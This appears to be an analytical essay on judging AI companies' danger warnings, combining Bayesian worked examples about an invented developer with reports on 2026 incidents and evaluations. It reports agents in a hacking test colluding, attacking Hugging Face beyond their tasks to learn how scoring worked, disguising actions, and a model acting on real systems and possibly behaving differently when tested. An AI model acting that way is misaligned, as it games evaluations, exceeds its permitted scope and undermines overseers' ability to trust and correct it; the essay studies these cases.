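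The laboratory trial soon became dated. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from AI models, reports that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published a new analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) conclude that both bad advice from the models and the participants' lack of hands-on skill held the AI group back. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with poorly worded questions.

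A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but nobody can predict its result from the old transcripts, because better advice helps only if the person receiving it can carry it out. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and the post describes a shortage of skilled people as a bigger obstacle than the money.

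### From the Hugging Face incident to a forecast

METR's president, Chris Painter, told U.S. senators in September 2026 that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). One of his subjects was the attack on Hugging Face, the incident behind Amodei's forecast that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months.

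METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what happened. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

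In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share messages and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. In their written reasoning, these agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

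Much of this effort was unnecessary. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they assumed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received perfect scores.

The forecast goes well beyond these events.

| | Observed in July 2026 | Added by the forecast |
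|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Hugging Face, and some other computers that the agents used along the way | Systems across the entire internet |
| **Aim** | Cheating on a test | An aim that leads agents to seize computers everywhere, or an indifference to doing so |
| **Capability** | Agents reached private data but did not find the general method of cheating they wanted | A much more capable swarm within a year |
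| **Persistence** | Most of the leading agents stopped early on 12 July, probably because something outside ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day | A botnet that survives attempts to remove it |

METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. Amodei may have good evidence on these points from elsewhere, but this report doesn't provide it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype the company never meant to release. This is more reassuring about the products the public uses than about the models developers run internally.

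Some evidence supports Amodei's description of a "fanatically devoted collective". More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours joined the attack, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But METR had to use AI models to analyse most of the material, and warns that the models' summaries may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities".

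Amodei's forecast is about what a swarm "could" do, so a direct test of capability would be better evidence than whether a takeover has happened by September 2027. Before March 2027, researchers could build a large simulated network with active defenders and decide in advance how many agents would attack it, how much computing power they would have, and how long they must keep control to succeed. If the most capable swarm available in September 2027, with its safeguards off, could not hold even a modest network against ordinary defenders, the forecast would look wrong. If the swarm succeeded, the forecast would look more plausible, though the internet is far larger and more varied than any simulation.

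Better behaviour would make a takeover less likely but would not refute Amodei's forecast, because it concerns a swarm as badly misaligned as the one in July. Researchers could study behaviour separately by putting newer models in a copy of the July situation and counting how many joined the attack. They could also repeat earlier assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could serve as a baseline.

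### "We cannot rule it out" and "it is dangerous"

A developer that says it cannot rule out a danger is describing the limits of its evidence, not claiming that its model is dangerous.

Suppose the manager of a water plant thinks there is a 0.20 probability that Larkfield's model could break in. Larkfield tests the model, and it fails to break in. The test would detect the danger 60% of the time if it existed and would never give a false alarm. Her odds therefore fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.10, a probability of about 0.09. Larkfield can truthfully announce that it has not ruled out the danger, even though its test has more than halved the probability. If she takes the announcement as a warning, she will raise her estimate when she should lower it.

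A developer may also have to say "we cannot rule it out" because an old test has stopped being useful. As long as AI models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could cite the results as evidence that the risk was low. The METR post on the laboratory trial explains that by 2025 many benchmarks had become too easy to clearly rule out the risk. A high score on such a benchmark is some evidence of danger, since a model that knows more biology can probably help more. Mostly, though, it means that companies have lost a piece of evidence that the risk is low, and the trial showed how far a high score can be from success in the laboratory.

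According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the danger from automated AI research as "low", but with less confidence, because the models had also reached the top of its best task-based tests of AI research ability.

METR then examined this part of the report with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both judgments can be true, because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a model crosses it before the danger arrives. A headline that Anthropic's models may have crossed a danger threshold would therefore mislead most readers, even though it would be close to true.

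It can be sensible to act on a danger that nobody has ruled out, as OpenAI did when it slowed the release of Astra. A water company might well disconnect its control system over a probability of 0.09 if disconnecting costs little and a break-in would be a disaster. The case for acting depends on the probability, the size of the possible harm and the cost of the precaution.

Readers can ask a developer what test result would have ruled out the danger. If such a result exists and the model did not produce it, the developer's claim is informative. If no feasible test could have ruled out the danger, the developer could make the same claim about every model it makes, so readers learn nothing about this one from the claim.

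### Access, records and effort

Outside evaluators can study only what a developer lets them see. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered, and the two agreed on seven questions. METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. At first METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and METR substantially revised its report.

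METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report describes. It also acknowledges that its staff knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

Evaluators also depend on the developer's records, which can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. They found a fourth incident in that set. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found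 no other incidents as severe. A sincerity test would not have revealed the omission, since Anthropic apparently believed its first count.

At least 96 of METR's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack contain actions that the agents had disguised. The disguises METR found were small trials and easy to spot, but it can't rule out more skilful ones that it missed. There was so much material that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, even though the same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

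Evaluators can also underestimate a model by not trying hard enough to draw out its abilities. AISI limited Mythos Preview to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt at a range. The model was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker with more money might get further. But the lack of defenders made the ranges too easy, so the success rate on a range could be higher or lower than it would be at a real company.

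### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs during another of AISI's hacking tests. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

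Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers replayed the scenario, but their outputs also mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. The cause matters because better training should carry over to real use, at least in part, whereas a model that behaves well because it has detected a test might behave differently when it detects no test.

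Recognition can also distort results in the other direction. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its records, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. A model that mistakes a real network for a simulated one may do things it would not do if it knew the network was real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may be aware of evaluations more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

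### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" was correct, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

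The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of only the public version would probably have been too reassured, and further proof of Anthropic's sincerity would not have corrected the mistake.

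The reviewers accepted the "low" rating mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A rating based on what models can't do needs rechecking whenever they improve. This rating covered Anthropic's models as of July, and the company had newer ones by the time the review appeared.

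## How much weight sincerity evidence deserves

A reader can combine a developer's warning with a test result, because each multiplies the odds that the danger is real. In the earlier calculation, a water plant manager began with a probability of 0.20 that the model made by Larkfield, the invented developer, could break into a typical plant. Larkfield's warning raised this to 0.43 if she had proof that Larkfield was sincere, and left it at 0.20 if she had proof that the warning was strategic.

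### Adding a test to the warning

Suppose an outside team then tests the model. Its test detects 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18, for a positive result and 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, for a negative one. If Larkfield is sincere, the manager's odds before the test are 0.75. A positive result raises them to 13.5, a probability of 0.93.

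The table also includes a weak test, which detects 60% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 40% of harmless cases.

| | Larkfield is sincere | Larkfield is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Strong test, positive | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Strong test, negative | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Weak test, positive | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Weak test, negative | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The result of the strong test matters far more than Larkfield's motive. A manager should be much more worried if the result is positive and Larkfield is known to be cynical than if the result is negative and Larkfield is known to be sincere.

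A positive result on the weak test has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, while a sincere warning has a ratio of 3. A sincere warning with no test leaves the manager with a probability of 0.43, but a strategic warning with a positive weak test leaves her with 0.27. So a test doesn't deserve more weight than a person's word merely because it is a test. Each piece of evidence deserves weight according to how far its likelihood ratio is from 1, in either direction, whatever its source. Real evaluations seldom come with known error rates, and some may be closer to the weak test than the strong one.

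Multiplying the ratios assumes that Larkfield and the test err independently. If the model is harmless, a false warning from Larkfield must not make the test more likely to give one. That assumption would fail if the outside team borrowed Larkfield's simulated plants, which lack ordinary alarms.

In the worst case, the test gives false alarms only on harmless models that a sincere Larkfield also wrongly warns about. Larkfield wrongly warns about 30% of harmless models and the test wrongly flags 5%, so the test would be wrong in one sixth of the cases where Larkfield is. A positive result after a sincere warning would then have a ratio of 0.90 divided by one sixth, or 5.4, and would raise the manager's estimate to 0.80 instead of 0.93. That is slightly below the 0.82 she would reach if the warning were strategic. Proof of sincerity would no longer help her, because the warning could not screen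 out any of the test's mistakes. An outside team that builds its own plants, with alarms, is therefore worth more than one that repeats Larkfield's test.

### When the motive changes the decision

The manager has to decide whether to disconnect her control system from the internet, and she doesn't need an exact probability to do that. If disconnecting costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* from a real danger, she should disconnect when the probability that the danger is real is greater than *C*/*L*.

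Suppose disconnecting would prevent an average loss *L* of $10 million if the model can break in. This average allows for the chance that nobody ever uses the model against her plant. Her threshold is then 0.10 if disconnecting costs $1 million, 0.35 if it costs $3.5 million and 0.60 if it costs $6 million.

| Threshold | Sincere warning, no test | Strategic warning, no test | Strong test positive, either motive | Strong test negative, either motive |
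|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Disconnect | Disconnect | Disconnect | Stay connected |
| 0.35 | Disconnect | Stay connected | Disconnect | Stay connected |
| 0.60 | Stay connected | Stay connected | Disconnect | Stay connected |

Learning the motive changes her choice only when her threshold for disconnecting is 0.35. At 0.10, even a cynical warning leaves the probability high enough to justify disconnecting, and at 0.60, even a sincere one doesn't raise it enough. The strong test decides all three cases without her needing to know the motive.

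We can also calculate what each kind of information is worth to her. Before she knows the motive, the warning has raised her probability of danger to 0.27, and she gives Larkfield about a 30% chance of being sincere. With a threshold of 0.35, she would stay connected. If she then learned that Larkfield was sincere, she would disconnect and save about $790,000 on average. A 30% chance of that saving is worth about $230,000, which is the most she should pay for perfect proof of the motive. The strong test would be worth about $1.4 million to her. At thresholds of 0.10 and 0.60, proof of the motive is worth nothing, while the test is worth about $450,000 and $740,000 respectively.

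The same reasoning applies to laws. Requiring developers to report serious incidents is a small burden, so a legislator could support it even if she thought their warnings were purely strategic. Halting development would be very disruptive, and she might want more than sincere warnings before voting for it. But if the possible loss is human extinction, she may need so little evidence of danger that she would act whatever the companies' motives were. She would then do better to ask whether a halt would work and how much disruption it would cause.

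### Hardwig on depending on experts

Most people can't test an AI model or judge someone else's test, so evidence about the source may be nearly all they have. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) defends relying on evidence about the source. He believes, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer, though he doesn't have the evidence for it himself. He argues that such a belief is rational if he has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it.

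Hardwig writes that someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. Scientists can't work everything out alone either. His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the 99 authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

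Hardwig says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. He adds that these objections matter more from a layperson than from another expert. Experts can test one another's arguments, so if one is biased, the others will find out. This is why a motive can matter to the manager but hardly matter to an engineer with access to Larkfield's model.

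Two of Hardwig's conditions limit how far this helps a developer. First, a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If a thousand people trust a senator, who trusts Larkfield's chief executive, who trusts a two-page summary, their belief still depends on the engineers' work with ten simulated plants. Second, deference makes sense only on questions that long and careful inquiry can help to answer. Whether a model can break into a network is such a question, but the chance of human extinction within ten years may not be. When even the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks a layperson should suspend belief if possible.

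### Goldman on choosing between experts

Experts do disagree about AI, and a layperson has to decide whom to believe. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that could help:

- the arguments that the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal qualifications
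- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right.

Sincerity tests provide only part of the fourth kind of evidence. Goldman distinguishes lying from subtler influences that make experts' opinions less likely to be accurate "even if sincere". He is most concerned about a bias that affects a whole field, because a layperson who checks one expert against another will find that they agree.

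Interests help a layperson choose between two sides only when one side has more of them, and in the AI dispute both sides have plenty. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that the claim that AI safety concerns are a paid campaign is being spread by industry insiders and political groups with their own motives for wanting AI left unregulated. He grants that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings. A reader who discounts everyone with an interest may have nobody left to consult. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, points out that lacking good reason to trust an expert's sincerity is not the same as having good reason to distrust it. When the manager didn't know Larkfield's motive, she had neither kind of reason, and the warning still raised her estimate a little.

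Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If somebody keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson can tell that the person knows something, even without understanding how the predictions are made.

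Some AI forecasts work the same way. In a survey that began in April 2026, experts predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3 hours for the public and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. Anyone will be able to compare these answers with the published measurements. Developers could publish dated predictions about their own models too, and a good record would give the manager evidence of Larkfield's competence that its private messages can't provide.

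### When agreement adds nothing

A warning doesn't always become more credible as more experts endorse it. Goldman shows this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the followers, even though each of them is right exactly as often as he is.

To measure what a second expert adds, Goldman takes the cases in which the first expert believes the claim and compares two probabilities:

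P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is true) / P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is false).

If this ratio is 1, the second opinion adds nothing for someone who has already heard the first. This is true of a blind follower, for whom both probabilities are 1. It is also true of an expert who agrees with the first 40% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The second expert's agreement counts only if they would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong.

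Suppose the manager has proof that Larkfield is sincere, so her probability is 0.43, and then hears that a university researcher shares its fear. If the researcher is as competent as Larkfield and reached her view independently, her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the manager's probability to 0.69. If the researcher only repeats what she heard from Larkfield, the manager should stay at 0.43, even though the researcher may be just as sincere.

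### Scott Alexander's case against a corporate plot

In his October 2026 essay, Alexander gives three reasons for rejecting the idea that AI companies' warnings are a corporate scheme. Their leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, experts outside the big companies are just as worried, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Together the reasons make a strong case against a plot, but they support different conclusions about the danger.

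The early warnings, such as Dario Amodei's in 2013, are evidence of sincerity. But Amodei's warning is better evidence of his general fear than of his belief in any particular claim he makes now. He did not predict in 2013, as he does now, that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6–12 months, so that warning can't show that he believes this forecast, let alone that it is right.

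Alexander also writes that Amodei argued with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, over safety and business. He describes Amodei as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and says he kept insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. It is hard to think Amodei was pretending, but a person who often says that things are too dangerous may also have a high rate of false alarms.

Agreement among outside experts is more direct evidence about the danger. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. People who own no shares in AI companies have no share price to protect, so the survey is good evidence against the plot. Its weight as evidence for the danger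 depends on whether the researchers are competent to judge the danger and reached their views independently.

David Karpf would deny that the people giving the warnings are independent. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he accepts that the insiders mean what they say, but adds that "just because *they* believe *it* doesn't mean *we* should believe *them*". He claims that practically everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear reasoning, and that its members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. This is a version of Goldman's guru problem in which a small group takes the guru's place.

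Karpf's objection works fairly well against some of the people Alexander names. Alexander lists Paul Christiano among those who kept warning about AI after leaving AI companies. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He no longer has an OpenAI salary that could explain his view. But he and Amodei were OpenAI's entire safety team in 2017, according to an interview Alexander quotes, and they had written a paper on AI safety together. Two people who developed their ideas together may well share mistakes. Christiano might still have caught an error that Amodei missed, so his agreement deserves some weight, but less than a stranger's would.

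Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, are further from that circle. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton had worked at Google until 2023. He adds that the third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. That gives LeCun an interest, but it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

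The survey is harder for Karpf to dismiss. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisation recruited the 2,778 researchers in its 2023 round by writing to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. It paid those who answered and called the subject "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. The median probability of extinction or something similar was 5%, both overall and among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. These people can't all have persuaded themselves of the danger in Rationalist forums.

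However, someone who can't remember thinking about a question is unlikely to know the answer, even though they are also unlikely to have been led astray by a community. People who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the wording of such surveys can change the results enormously. Researchers' median estimate for the date of "full automation of labor" differed by more than 69 years from their median estimate for when machines could do most jobs as well as people.

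Survey results also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave an average probability of 50.5% to a question about extinction similar to one in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the average was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to differences in wording, answer format and date. AI Impacts took more care to avoid self-selection, but only 15% of the researchers it contacted took part, and it accepts that safety researchers were probably more likely to reply. There were too few safety researchers to have produced the survey's 5% median.

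AI Impacts treats the figures as rough estimates. It argues that they show some people who work in AI are worried, and that they justify serious investigation of the risk. That seems about right. The survey is a better reason to test for danger than Amodei's long record of concern, but neither can replace testing.

The survey also doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned". AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% among researchers in both industry and universities, but the two groups' medians could still differ a good deal. Outside experts and company leaders clearly differ on the speed of progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises a panel of experts whose median member expected much less progress than the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. A reader could therefore cite outside experts to support the general concern,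 but not every date a company gives.

Alexander's third reason, that a plot would be foolish, is about what the companies gain. If warnings hurt a company's business, each one is stronger evidence of danger, as in the earlier model. Alexander's critics think alarm attracts investors. Evidence about how investors and customers react would be more useful here than another story about anyone's character.

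### Evidence that only the developer holds

Outsiders sometimes have to rely on a developer because nobody else has seen the evidence. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 included people who work on models the public can't use. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that frontier companies are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Outsiders could not check this at the time. Another signatory, Dawn Song, based her comment on results from CyberGym and ExploitGym, two tests of hacking skill. Her sincerity matters less because other researchers can run those tests.

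When a developer reports a private test, its honesty can matter a great deal. The strong test's ratio of 18 falls to about 6.3 if the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that whoever reports the result would announce a positive whatever happened. The chance of a positive report is then 0.91 if the danger is real and 0.145 if it isn't. A manager who began at 0.20 would reach 0.61 instead of 0.82. Even a small doubt about honesty removes much of the value of a very good test, because false reports soon outnumber the test's own false alarms.

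Proof of sincerity would restore the full ratio of 18 if it showed that the developer had reported its result honestly and completely. It could do so only because the reported result came from a strong test.

Readers have to trust outside evaluators too, since most know the results only from what the evaluators publish. A layperson who relies on tests rather than warnings still has to trust someone, but she can choose whom, and for what. It is usually easier to believe that a government institute has accurately reported ten test attempts than that a chief executive has correctly predicted the next decade. If several teams with different employers get the same result, she depends less on the honesty of any one of them.

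### Promises and audits

Sincerity matters more for promises than for danger claims, because a company largely controls whether it keeps its word. Suppose Larkfield promises to let outside engineers inspect every new model, and that sincere developers keep such promises 80% of the time and strategic ones 30% of the time. The manager's estimate that Larkfield will keep its promise should then be 50 percentage points higher if the company is proven sincere than if it is proven strategic. For the danger claim, the difference is 23 points.

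But someone can believe in a danger without meaning to keep a promise about it. Karpf thinks this is true of AI executives. He expects them to abandon their promises "as soon as those promises become inconvenient", partly because each has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his own company winning. If Karpf is right, a sincere fear could even make an executive more likely to break a promise to slow down, since he would think it disastrous to let a less careful rival get ahead. To predict whether Anthropic will go on giving outside evaluators the access Amodei promised, one should look more at how it has treated earlier promises when they became hard to keep than at how much its staff worry about AI.

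Evidence of sincerity can also help inspectors decide where to begin. If they have time to test only ten models and choose ten that developers like Larkfield have sincerely warned about, they should expect to find about four real dangers, compared with about two if the warnings were strategic. A researcher's private message about one frightening result may be even more useful, because inspectors can learn from it which model to test and what to look for.

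Larkfield's likely motive also affects what the inspectors should check. If the company is probably sincere, its mistakes are most likely in the tests, so the inspectors should find out whether the simulated plants had alarms and up-to-date software. If it is probably strategic, they should first ask for the complete logs, to see how many attacks failed and whether anyone left those failures out. Either way, they should not spend all their time on developers that give warnings, because a company that has said nothing may have a harmless model or may never have checked whether its model is dangerous.
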